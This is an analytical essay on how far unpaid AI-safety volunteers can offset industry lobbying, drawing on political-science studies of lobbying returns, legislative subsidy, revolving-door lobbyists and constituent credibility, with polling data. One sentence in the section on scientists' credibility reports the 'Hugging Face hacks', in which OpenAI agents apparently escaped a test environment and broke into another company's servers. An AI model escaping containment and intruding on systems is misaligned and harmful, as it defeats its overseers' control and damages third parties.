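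The two studies' findings are more similar than they look. Gilens and Page's model, which includes the public, the affluent and the interest groups, explains about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, close to the "less than five percent" from the 98 issues. An influence that small is easy to miss in 98 cases, though easy to detect in 1,779. The effect sizes are also similar. Gilens and Page's range of 16 to 47 percent runs from near-united opposition to near-united support, while the 98 issues gave a range of 17 to 32 percent for a more ordinary difference in resources.

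Gilens and Page counted which interest groups supported or opposed a proposal, not how much they spent. Many of the groups came from *Fortune* magazine's Power 25 list of the strongest lobbies. Lobbyists mostly work on issues the public hasn't heard of, but the proposals in the study came from opinion polls, which mostly ask about familiar ones.

Some disagreement remains. Baumgartner and colleagues also counted the Power 25 groups on each side. The count did not predict success, although its correlation with a side's total resources was 0.73. On 17 of the issues they studied, Power 25 groups were on opposite sides, which would cancel out some of their influence.

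Gilens and Page's findings are worse news for the volunteers than those from the 98 issues. If both are roughly right, neither industry money nor public opinion is decisive. Constituents would need to do more than agree with a policy, such as convincing a legislator that it will affect how they vote.

All this evidence is old. The interviews behind the 98 issues ended in 2002, before super PACs existed and long before technology companies became some of the biggest spenders in Washington. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same issues to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. Their abstract doesn't include the answers.

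### Rich and poor on the same side

Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons why resources might matter and still fail to predict who wins, one of which is that rich and poor groups often work together. In one of the 98 cases, drug companies and AIDS activists, who opposed each other over generic drugs, jointly asked Congress to pay for medicine for people without adequate insurance. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500, and the coalition won more funding. In another case, telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups to give it a human face.

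All groups on the same side of an issue are counted as having the same outcome, so when a drug company and a small charity win together, the charity counts as a poor group that won, even if the company's money made the difference. Such alliances were common, since the correlation between a group's lobbying spending and that of its allies was only 0.17.

Rich and poor groups lobbied on the same side, which explains why a single group's wealth predicts so little about who wins. It explains less about whole sides, because the correlations were still close to zero when the researchers added up everyone's resources on each side. But if each side has some rich members, the mixing also makes their total resources similar, so neither has much of an advantage.

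The poor groups in the study often won alongside rich ones, so their record doesn't show how a poor group of volunteers would do alone.

### Policies that lobbying has already shaped

Another objection is that the study starts too late. For years, banks profited from a student loan system in which they charged the fees and the government guaranteed repayment, and they preserved it through one Congress after another. By the time the study began, earlier lobbying had already given the wealthy much of what they wanted, so there was less left to gain from further spending.

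The researchers agree, and they compare policy to a share price, which reflects what a company is worth but doesn't tell you whether the price will rise or fall tomorrow. Similarly, existing policy can be heavily biased towards the rich while the next change is as likely to go against them as for them. On this view, a weak correlation between money and new outcomes doesn't show whether the overall result is fair.

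The objection is weaker for AI. There are few federal rules on advanced AI, presumably more because the technology is new than because anyone won a long fight against them, so the companies still have more to gain from lobbying. The next few laws may set the terms for a long time, and the study offers little evidence on how much money matters when a policy is first written, because nearly all the disputes it covered were about changing existing programmes.

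### Issues that nobody lobbied on

The sample contains only issues that at least one organisation was working on, so it leaves out any problem that no group could afford to raise. If a company got what it wanted because no one thought to object, the researchers would have learned of it only if the company's lobbyist happened to mention it.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* found signs that business influences which issues get lobbied on. Companies, trade associations and professional groups made up 74 percent of the organisations that named an issue for the study, but only 48 percent of the major players on those issues. Citizen groups made up 15 percent of the organisations that named an issue and 26 percent of the major players, so they were prominent in fights that business had mostly chosen. In Gallup polls from the period, the public's top concerns were crime, the economy and international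 affairs, while lobbyists were busiest with health, the environment and transport. Hardly any of the study's 98 issues concerned unemployment benefits or the minimum wage.

Lobbying money could have little effect on who wins a policy fight but a large effect on which fights happen. The study can't rule this out, and the researchers don't try to. They conclude that business has a distinct advantage in setting the agenda, even if it doesn't always win afterwards.

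AI safety volunteers have partly escaped this problem, because Congress already has bills on testing, evaluation and banning superintelligence. But volunteers can ask for a named bill only if someone has written it. Citizen groups, with few staff, tend to concentrate on the biggest and most contentious issues, while companies can pursue many smaller ones at once.

### Spending that follows the threat

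The most serious problem is that companies spend more when they expect a hard fight. This can completely hide the effect of lobbying, as an invented example shows.

Let a firm's chance of winning, in percentage points, be

50 + 5*S* − 5*D*,

where *S* is its spending in millions of dollars and *D* is the difficulty of the fight. Each million buys 5 points, and each unit of difficulty costs 5. Now suppose that firms spend one million dollars for every unit of difficulty.

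| Difficulty | Chance without lobbying | Spending | Chance with lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0 | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | $1 million | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | $2 million | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | $4 million | 50% |

Every firm wins half the time, so the correlation between spending and success is zero. But without lobbying, the firm in the hardest fight would have won 20 percentage points less often. A researcher who saw only the last two columns might conclude that lobbying doesn't work.

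Small changes to the example produce different results. If firms spent only half a million dollars per unit of difficulty, the firm in the hardest fight would spend $2 million and win 40 percent of the time, while the firm with no opposition would spend nothing and win 50 percent of the time. The biggest spenders would then win least often, even though each million would still raise their chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

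The bias can also go the other way. Suppose lobbying does nothing, so that the chance of winning is 50 − 5*D*, but firms spend more on fights they expect to win. The easy fights would attract the most spending and produce the most wins, so spending would correlate with winning even though it had no effect. The researchers report that interest groups do look for issues that seem "ripe". So one can't tell from a correlation alone how much money matters, or even whether the estimate is too high or too low.

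The 98 issues offer some evidence that groups spend more when they face more opposition. Sides with more resources reported more active opposition (a correlation of 0.19), and the resources of opposing sides rose together (0.44 on issues where policy didn't change and 0.40 where it did). Baumgartner and colleagues say that the decision to devote resources to an issue depends on the chance of success and on what rivals are doing. Their later model partly accounts for this by comparing each side with its opponents and allowing for opposition from the White House, Congress and organised groups. But it records opposition mainly as present or absent, which is a crude measure of how hard a fight is.

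Lobbying on AI may follow the same pattern. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending has grown as AI bills have multiplied, although their other business in Washington has grown too. If the companies respond to threats, the industry will probably spend more against a bill that volunteers have made more likely to pass. In the example, volunteers who add one unit of difficulty take 5 points from the firm, which can regain them by spending another million dollars.

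### How far AI bills resemble the 98 issues

The weak link between lobbying money and success was found in disputes where the sides usually had similar resources, included both rich and poor groups, and fought over changes to an existing programme. AI bills meet some of these conditions, and which ones they meet depends on what the volunteers ask for.

The volunteers have a wealthy ally, Anthropic, in the fight over federal pre-emption. They are also defending existing policy, since states can make their own AI rules unless Congress stops them. In the study, defenders had a 29 percent chance of keeping a policy for two years even with the administration against them, while sides seeking change against the administration had a 6 percent chance of getting any change. The typical findings from the study's 98 issues apply fairly well here, though a volunteer who wins such a fight will have trouble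 showing that she did more than Anthropic did.

Volunteers who ask for a pause or a ban on superintelligence have no such ally, so their side would consist almost entirely of small groups. The average business in the study outspent the average citizen group by about six to one, and the gap between Meta and PauseAI US is far wider. A fight over a ban would resemble the seven issues on which defenders of existing policy had a large lead, and policy changed on one of those seven.

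The volunteers would also face a hostile White House. In the study, the administration actively defended existing policy on 18 issues. Policy changed significantly on one of these within two years and on three within four years, and in one of those three a new president had reversed his predecessor's position. ACT UP beat the drug companies because Clinton was on its side. President Trump opposes anything that might slow the AI industry, so presidential support looks out of reach for the volunteers for now.

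Requests for outside testing or published safety plans are an intermediate case, because Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want some regulation. If the companies lobby for the same text as the volunteers, the volunteers have rich allies, as poor groups in the study often did. But if the companies support a bill while their lobbyists weaken its provisions, the companies and the volunteers are on different sides, because the researchers defined sides by the outcome each group wanted.

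AI bills are probably also larger fights than most in the 98-issue study. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, found that the median issue in a random sample of 137 lobbying issues involved only 15 interest groups. AI legislation surely draws more, counting the technology companies, their trade associations, the safety groups and the copyright owners. Only seven of the 98 issues had a very high public profile. Policy changed significantly on four of them, a higher rate than on the rest, but seven cases are too few to support a rule.

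None of the 98 issues was a state bill, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether money decides outcomes in the California or Illinois legislatures, which have passed much of the law on AI so far.

The side with more money may have an advantage over many years even if it has none in a single vote. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying had begun before the researchers arrived and was still going on after the first two years. The campaign for infant hearing tests took a decade to win its first federal grants. The phone tax campaign had money, popular support and no organised opponent, but it failed in 2000 because the Senate ran out of time. It won a partial victory through the courts six years later. A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) argues that a 40 percent rate of policy change is high by Washington standards. Nobody knows which issue will move next, so according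 to the commentary, groups with a long-term strategy and the resources to carry it out have the advantage. A company can keep lobbyists in place for ten years, while PauseAI US was raising money one year at a time when it funded its work for 2025.

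## What professional lobbying buys

Lobbyists can change a law without changing anyone's vote. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy proposals through Congress in 2007 and 2008 and found that 72 percent never reached the floor of either chamber. Committees had already decided what happened to them, usually by taking no action. Money could therefore have a large effect at this stage, even though the side with more of it wins contested issues only about half the time. Much of what lobbying money buys is necessary work before a vote.

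### Free work for allies

Scholars used to explain lobbying as either trading campaign contributions for votes or persuading legislators. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that neither explanation fits what lobbyists do. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them and seldom approach undecided ones. If they are buying votes, the price is implausibly low. One careful estimate implies that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by adding about $180 to their contributions. Legislative offices also welcome policy groups that have neither money nor large memberships.

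Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is mainly a subsidy, in the form of free work for legislators who already share the lobbyist's goals. They assume that influencing a policy takes effort, and that a legislator cares about several issues, some more than others, but has too little time and staff for all of them, while a lobbyist specialises in one or two. The legislator's office may therefore agree with the lobbyist completely and still do nothing, because nobody there has time.

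Lobbyists can help legislators act on views they already hold. Suppose a House member supports a bill to require outside testing of advanced AI systems, and her one staffer for AI also covers energy and veterans. A lobbyist on the same side sends him draft text for an amendment, a section-by-section critique of the current bill and a count of which committee members are likely to support it. The draft saves him days of work, the critique lets him answer a hostile colleague, and the member uses the count to decide which three people to phone.

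How much a lobbyist gains from helping an office depends on how the office uses the time it saves. Suppose a staffer spends 10 of his 40 weekly hours on AI, and the lobbyist writes a speech that would have taken him four hours. If he divides the saved time as he divides the rest of his week, only one of those hours goes to AI, and the other three go to issues such as energy and veterans. In an office that already spent three-quarters of its time on AI, three of the four hours would go to AI. This is why Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to help their strongest allies most.

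Hall and Deardorff think lobbying in practice usually works more like a matching grant, because the office has to contribute its own work. Only the member can offer an amendment or ask a colleague for a vote as a favour. If the lobbyist adds an hour of work for every hour the staffer spends on the testing bill, the staffer's 10 hours produce 20 hours' worth of work. Since his time on AI now achieves more, he may move another five hours to it, for a total of 30 hours' worth. Those five hours come out of his work on energy and veterans' issues. Hall and Deardorff see an ethical problem here even though no legislator has done anything improper, because the issues whose supporters can afford lobbyists get the most work.

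Committee leaders are especially good recipients of this help because they have more staff and more control over the agenda. Lobbyists don't help legislators who oppose them, so the two sides mostly work in different offices. While the testing bill's supporters help one member, a company's lobbyist may be helping another write an exemption from it. Researchers who compare lobbyists' visits with votes will miss most of this work.

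Volunteers can supply some of this help. Hall and Deardorff expect offices to welcome like-minded public interest groups, and they cite Jeffrey Berry, who also worked on the study of 98 issues, on citizen groups' reputation for credible research. But they don't conclude that such groups cancel out business lobbying, because groups with more money can produce more of the same help. A volunteer without legal training can't write an amendment that will survive a committee lawyer's reading, but she can deliver one that an advocacy group's lawyer wrote and explain why she wants it.

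Constituents, unlike a subsidy, can also change how much an office cares about an issue. Hall and Deardorff give the example of parents who learn that air pollution harms children with asthma. If the parents are numerous and worried enough, a member who already favours clean air will spend more time on it, a member who opposes tighter rules will do less to fight them, and a member in the middle may switch sides. So volunteers might lead an ally to spend more hours on a testing bill, and a professional lobbyist could make each of those hours more productive.

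Hall and Deardorff argue that direct persuasion makes sense only when a legislator has weak views on an issue, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is uncommon because most legislators' positions on most issues are hard to change. Positions on AI may be easier to change, since many legislators have had little reason to take one until recently. If so, undecided offices would be better targets for volunteers than the theory suggests.

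### The value of a former boss

Companies also pay for lobbyists whom legislators already know. A former staffer has both contacts and expertise, so it is hard to tell how much of her fee pays for each. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separates the two by looking at what happens to her fees when the legislator she once worked for leaves Congress. She loses a contact in office but keeps her expertise.

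The researchers matched lobbying firms' reports from 1998 to 2008 with the job histories of former congressional staffers who had become lobbyists. In that period, 233 of these lobbyists saw a former boss leave Congress, in about half the cases because the boss retired. The researchers compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the departure. The control group was lobbyists who had worked for legislators in the same party and chamber who stayed.

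When a senator left office, the revenue of a lobbyist who had worked for him fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the median former staffer. Revenue hadn't been falling beforehand, but it dropped within six months and was still about 20 percent lower three years later. The $182,000 includes the full value of contracts the lobbyist shared with colleagues, so it isn't a cut in her salary.

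The loss was larger when the departing legislator was more powerful. Lobbyists lost 36 percent when the senator they had worked for sat on the Finance Committee and 31 percent when the senator sat on Appropriations. A House member's departure had no clear effect on average, but lobbyists lost 35 percent if the member sat on Ways and Means, the House's tax-writing committee. Former staffers of legislators who sat on none of these committees had no detectable loss.

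Blanes i Vidal and colleagues conclude that clients pay for access to people in power, and that theories of lobbying as pure expertise leave this out. They have no direct evidence that the clients got better laws in return. Lobbyists also kept three-quarters of the revenue after the senator left, so clients were paying for much more than that one relationship. A connection may work partly by getting a lobbyist's free drafting read sooner, which would make the subsidy more effective.

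Volunteers can't hire former congressional staff, though a retired staffer might volunteer. They can build a relationship with current staff, as the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition has done with one House member's office, but this takes months and covers only that office. Volunteers also have standing as constituents only with the members who represent them, while a company anywhere in the country can hire a committee chair's former aide.

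### Following a clause from mark-up to rule-making

A bill can change many times after its sponsors announce it. At a mark-up, committee members debate and amend it. If the House and Senate pass different versions, a conference committee or the party leaders settle on a final one. A federal agency may then write the rules that determine what the law requires in practice, such as which tests a developer must run. Companies can ask for changes at every stage, sometimes at short notice.

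A provision can also move from one bill to another. Each proposal Kang tracked appeared in three bills on average. In one case, a House energy bill would have extended a tax credit for solar power. The bill failed, but Congress put the extension into the 2008 bailout of the financial industry, which passed, so anyone following only the energy bill would have missed it.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025 in its report *Generative Influence*. AI would have ranked fourth among the issues that OpenSecrets tracks, behind the federal budget, taxes and health, although Public Citizen warns that the two counts use different methods. In *Feeling the Elephant*, an analysis of disclosure reports, cainhillier argues that big technology companies dominate the information that reaches congressional staff. Venture capital firms and trade associations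 also lobby steadily on export controls, copyright and safety. The disclosure reports show how often the companies lobbied, but not whether staff believed them.

Some important decisions are made outside Congress, in the White House, where volunteers have no local representative to visit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes a televised White House meeting on December 10, 2025, at which the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman sat with President Trump, the commerce secretary and technology executives. The next day Trump signed an order intended to thwart state AI rules. The timing doesn't prove that the meeting influenced the order, but Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that AI policy has largely come from the White House down.

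A local leader who gives PauseAI US five to ten hours a week can't watch all of this. She also can't bargain as a lobbyist does, by telling an office which change would end a client's opposition. But one paid person can follow a bill and alert thousands of volunteers when a vote is near. Anyone may also comment on a proposed federal rule, though technical evidence is more useful to an agency than a hundred copies of the same letter. Volunteers therefore need a few professionals to tell them when and where to act, who would cost much less than a company's lobbying team.

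### What a narrow provision is worth

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying comes from a 2004 tax break. Congress temporarily cut the top tax rate on foreign profits that multinational companies brought home from 35 percent to 5.25 percent. Companies had to disclose how much they brought back, so researchers could work out what each one saved. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared those savings with what the companies had spent lobbying for the break and found a return of more than $220 for every dollar.

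Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009) cites a newspaper report that 93 large companies spent $283 million on tax lobbying and saved more than $62 billion. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to the University of Kansas's report on its own researchers' work, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

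The $220 is one total divided by another, so it measures the effect of lobbying only if Congress would not have passed the tax break without it. In all, 843 companies used the lower rate, far more than the 93, and a company that had spent nothing on lobbying paid the same rate as Eli Lilly. Mazza said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

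Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to isolate the effect of extra spending on the same tax break. Companies with the most foreign profits had the most reason to lobby, so a simple comparison would attribute to lobbying some savings that came from having more money abroad. To separate the two, they used the politics of the member of Congress who had received the most campaign money from each company, reasoning that a company with a conservative ally could spend less to win a tax cut. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, roughly a seventh of the earlier ratio. That is still a very large return, but the estimate is valid only if the ally's politics had no other connection with how much the company brought home.

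Chen and colleagues' history of the provision shows why it helps to have lobbyists already in place when an opportunity arises. Before 2004 a corporate tax break had little chance because the public deficit was growing. Then the European Union imposed tariffs over an American export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies with profits abroad lobbied for a share of the money. One coalition had more than fifty members. Exporters without foreign profits wanted a different tax break, and they got one too. A group that needed six months to recruit and train its members would have arrived too late.

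Kang's study of energy proposals found far smaller effects. Energy companies and their trade associations spent $607.9 million on lobbying in the two years she studied, but their reports don't show how much went to each proposal. She therefore built a model in which coalitions for coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy each decide how much to spend on each proposal, taking their rivals into account. She estimated that lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points. If nobody else lobbied, one coalition would need to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points.

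That small change can still be worth the cost. Kang estimates that the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, and 1.2 percent of $500 million is $6 million, twice the cost. Across all the proposals, she puts the average return at 137 to 152 percent. Kang assumes that companies spend sensibly, so her estimates can't show whether they waste money.

If Kang's estimate held for AI, a volunteer campaign that changed a clause's chance of passing by one percentage point would offset about $2.5 million of lobbying. Nobody knows whether a campaign can do that, and energy policy in 2007 may be a poor guide to AI. Kang also warns, in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), that her results exclude lobbying over which proposals Congress considers. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that on the 2009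 climate bill, lobbying by firms that expected to lose money was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain. AI companies resisting a strict rule may have the same advantage.

Taxpayers had little reason to fight over any single energy credit, and most voters will never read a clause worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a company. *Lobbying and Taxes*, which covers all US firms with public accounts, reports a similar pattern for tax breaks. Firms that lobbied more in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next, while the cost to the government appeared modest.

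### Quiet clauses in a front-page bill

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business is most powerful when the public isn't paying attention. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), describes its comparison of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which focuses on the rules for hostile takeovers. Few voters pay attention to these rules, and according to Culpepper (2011), the managers who get to write them rely more on their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators than on campaign donations. His contrasting case is executive pay, which does make voters angry.

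Voters can follow a bill without following its definitions, so AI's front-page coverage may reduce the companies' power over AI laws less than one would expect from this argument. If an amendment raised the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from 10²⁵ computing operations to 10²⁶, a system trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would escape the bill's halt on development, and most headlines about the bill would stay the same. An exemption for companies below a certain revenue, or a clause that lets developers choose their own evaluators, could weaken a testing law with just as little public notice.

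Nobody has measured whether AI lobbyists win more often on clauses than on whole bills. The 2004 tax holiday fits the pattern of winning on clauses, since Congress passed it within a larger act whose supporters promoted it as a way to make American businesses and workers more competitive. Federal pre-emption of state AI laws is a counterexample. It began as a legal technicality, and in cainhillier's data, nearly all the pre-emption filings in the 119th Congress before mid-2025 concerned financial institutions. It has since become one of the most prominent fights over AI.

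Pre-emption shows that people can draw public attention to an obscure clause. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles that build on Culpepper's work, also argues that a policy area's salience depends on what people do and isn't fixed. Volunteers are well suited to drawing this attention, but a phone call about a computing threshold is harder to explain than one about pre-emption ("don't let Congress cancel our state's law"). An expert first has to notice a change to the threshold and say in a sentence why the change matters.

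### Lobbying that wastes money

Companies may also get much less for their money than the volunteers fear. Some spending only cancels out a rival's, as Nvidia's and Anthropic's may on chip exports. Kang estimates that competing coalitions cancelled 20 percent of each other's direct effects, and she says lobbying may be close to a zero-sum game. Axios notes that in past technology debates the industry couldn't stay united once companies' interests diverged.

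Chen and colleagues add that managers may spend some of the company's money on politics for their own benefit rather than as an investment. Lobbying can also hurt the company. *Follow the Money*, a study of corporate lobbying and government contracts, finds that stocks of high-lobbying firms earn 6 to 8 percent more a year, which compensates investors for political risk. That risk raises the firms' cost of capital, and they do less research as a result.

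The estimated return of $220 per dollar of lobbying probably reflects a few provisions that happened to pass and leaves out the many campaigns that failed. If lobbying usually returned that much, it would be strange that companies spend so little on it.

Volunteers don't need to match the industry's spending dollar for dollar. A budget figure doesn't show how much of the money paid for useful drafting and how much paid for a lobbyist to sit in meetings because a competitor's lobbyist was there. But even if some of it is wasted, volunteers don't benefit unless somebody on their side is doing the useful work too.

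### Tasks volunteers can take on

The table sorts the tasks in a lobbying campaign by who can do them. The markings are judgements, since none of these studies tested volunteers on these tasks. "Expert help" means a lawyer, a technical researcher or a paid policy specialist at an advocacy group.

| Task | Volunteers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show an allied office that local voters care, so that it spends more time on AI | Can do | Only constituents can speak as local voters |
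| Ask for a member's support before a close public vote | Can do | They need to know only the date and the request |
| Make an obscure clause a public issue | With expert help | An expert has to find the clause and explain it simply |
| Write a section-by-section critique of a bill | With expert help | It takes legal and technical knowledge |
| Draft an amendment | With expert help | A lawyer has to write it, but a constituent can deliver it |
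| Count likely votes | With expert help | Volunteers can report what many offices tell them, but someone has to check and combine the answers |
| Comment on an agency's proposed rule | With expert help | Anyone may comment, but technical evidence is more useful |
| Follow a clause every day through mark-up, conference and other bills | Cannot do | It is a full-time job |
| Use a former staffer's relationship with a committee chair | Cannot do | A volunteer rarely has one, and it may lose its value when the chair leaves |
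| Offer to drop a company's opposition in return for a change | Cannot do | Only the company can make that offer |

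## Why lawmakers may believe an unpaid constituent

The case for volunteers also depends on lawmakers' offices giving a constituent's word more weight than a paid lobbyist's. Her vote is one reason they might, but not the only one.

### Four kinds of credibility

People who call constituents "credible" may mean that the constituents have a vote, have no money at stake, went to some trouble to visit, or know the subject. One of these can be true of a visitor without the others.

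A single vote almost never decides an election, so a constituent's vote matters mainly as evidence of how others might vote. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to work on problems such as AI risk, argues that lawmakers' offices hear from almost nobody on most issues, so they often take one personal letter or visit as a sign that other voters are worried too. The constituent's vote also has to depend on AI policy, because a visitor who will support the member's party regardless gives the member no electoral reason to back an AI bill.

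Most volunteers gain nothing financially from the laws they ask for, while a company's lobbyist represents a client with a great deal to gain. Companies face suspicion of self-interest even when they ask for regulation. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who also wants AI guardrails, wondered aloud whether AI chief executives might be "self-interested" and want a monopoly, according to CBS News. Many of his voters probably share his doubt. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025.

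Constituents can have money at stake too. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry about AI is that self-driving trucks will take his job. But many other voters share his interest, so a legislator has little reason to discount it.

The trouble and expense people take on are evidence of how much they care about an issue. A volunteer who takes a day off work and pays her own fare to Washington probably cares a lot. A lobbyist makes the same visit as part of her job, so it shows only that her client cares, which congressional staff already know.

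The table gives the typical case for four kinds of visitor.

| Visitor | Vote in the district | Money at stake | Personal cost of coming | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer constituent | Yes | Usually none | High | Her own work and community |
| Company lobbyist | Rarely, though the company may employ people there | The client's profits | None | The bill, the industry and Congress |
| Scientist | Only with her own legislators | Depends on her employer and funders | Some, if nobody pays her to come | The technology |
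| Paid AI safety advocate | Only with her own legislators | A salary from donors who worry about AI | None | The policy arguments and often the bill |

A volunteer's vote and costly trip are evidence that people in the district care about AI, but not that an AI system could escape human control. A staffer can believe everything she says about her neighbours and still think the danger is remote. To judge the danger, the staffer would do better to ask a scientist, preferably one with no stake in the answer.

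Scientists can also make their warnings more credible by making a personal sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that advanced AI could one day kill people. Wiblin believes that Coxon's resignation did more to build support in Congress for acting on AI than anything except the Hugging Face hacks, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. If Wiblin is right, the resignation may have influenced Congress more than the volunteers' meetings did.

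### What a visit is evidence of

An action is good evidence for a claim if people would seldom take it when the claim was false. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal. Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) applied the idea to interest groups that get the public to contact legislators. Polls often show legislators what voters prefer, but not how much they care. A group can more easily get people to write, call or march when they already care about an issue, so the contact is evidence of how much the issue matters to them.

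Lobbyists also have reasons to exaggerate. Ainsworth (1993), in *Regulating Lobbyists and Interest Group Influence*, argued that legislators can learn more from lobbyists by making lobbying harder or more expensive, because people with little at stake will then stay away. An office that expects people to request a meeting weeks ahead and travel to Washington filters its visitors this way, intentionally or not.

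An invented example shows how much a visit could matter. Suppose a staffer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that many voters in the district care about AI risk. Then five constituents come to talk about it. He thinks the chance of such a visit is 0.6 if many voters care and 0.1 if few do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40 percent.

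In a hypothetical group of 100 districts like this one, many voters care in ten, and six of those ten send visitors. Few voters care in the other 90, but nine of those send visitors anyway. Many voters therefore care in six of the 15 districts that send visitors.

The staffer still thinks it more likely than not that few voters care, but the visit changes what the office does if the office would spend more time on AI once the chance that many voters care passed one in four. If the office needs better than even odds, the visit isn't enough on its own, but a second group of five with no connection to the first would raise the estimate to 80 percent.

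If nobody comes, that is also evidence, and the staffer's estimate falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent. The change is small, but an office that never hears about AI has a reason to spend its time on something else.

### Meetings that a national group arranged

Suppose instead that a national group can find five people and book a meeting in half of the 90 districts where few voters care. Then 45 of those districts send visitors, along with the same six where many voters care. A visit raises the staffer's estimate of the chance that many voters in the district care from 10 percent to only 6 in 51, or about 12 percent.

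The visitors in this version may be just as sincere, and they give up just as much to make the trip. But the staffer can no longer tell whether they came because the district is worried or because somebody organised them. A shared script makes this worse, since five people who use the same phrases provide little more evidence than one.

This is a real problem for lobby days, but 0.5 is probably far too high for a House district. The sixty or so people with meetings at PauseCon would come to about one per state if spread evenly across the country. A group that size can't send five constituents to most House offices, so five visitors from one district would suggest local support that the group hadn't created. Five Californians visiting their senator would be much weaker evidence of such support.

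The staffer has to guess how the visitors came to be there from small clues, such as whether they can answer questions that the script doesn't cover and whether they come back. A volunteer's explanation of how AI affects her is useful here because it is the hardest part of the meeting for an organiser to write. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that form letters and identical emails "count for much less".

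### Do volunteers speak for other voters?

Volunteers who train for a weekend to warn Congress about human extinction are not typical voters, so a staffer could reasonably wonder whether the rest of the district agrees with them. Poll results differ depending on whether the question is about regulating AI, halting its development, or how much voters care about the issue.

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In March 2026, 74 percent told Quinnipiac University (2026) that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it, up from 69 percent in April 2025. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach.

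Pre-emption was the least popular proposal in that survey. Only 16 percent of voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute. A volunteer who opposes pre-emption therefore has most voters on her side, but she might lose much of that support if Congress paired pre-emption with real federal standards. Half of voters would let states act only until Congress passes federal rules, and just 20 percent would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

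The institute works on AI policy, and some of its questions are easy to agree with. It found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) ran a harder test of public support, surveying 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured five regulatory proposals then before Congress. Gallup likewise found that Americans prefer to keep rules for safety and security even if development slows.

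CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI to slow down but not necessarily to stop. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64 percent thought it was moving too fast. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent rejected the idea that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6 percent thought it would be irresponsible not to create it.

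Those last two polls asked about AI in general. PauseAI US wants to pause only the most capable systems, and ControlAI wants to ban only superintelligence, so a voter could oppose stopping AI and still support either request. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which also funds PauseAI US, asked about expert-level and superhuman AI. Majorities thought its benefits were good reasons to develop it and its risks were good reasons not to. Someone who accepts both arguments could support or oppose a pause. A volunteer who asks for one can fairly claim that most voters want to slow AI down, but not that most want to stop it.

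Voters also care less about AI than about the cost of living. Pew Research Center asked 5,062 adults shortly before the midterms how concerned they were about various economic issues (*Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*, 2026).

| Issue | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Price of gasoline and energy | 74% |
| Price of food and consumer goods | 73% |
| Cost of healthcare | 69% |
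| Cost of housing | 66% |
| Role of AI in the economy | 50% |
| People unable to find jobs | 48% |
| Stock market | 21% |

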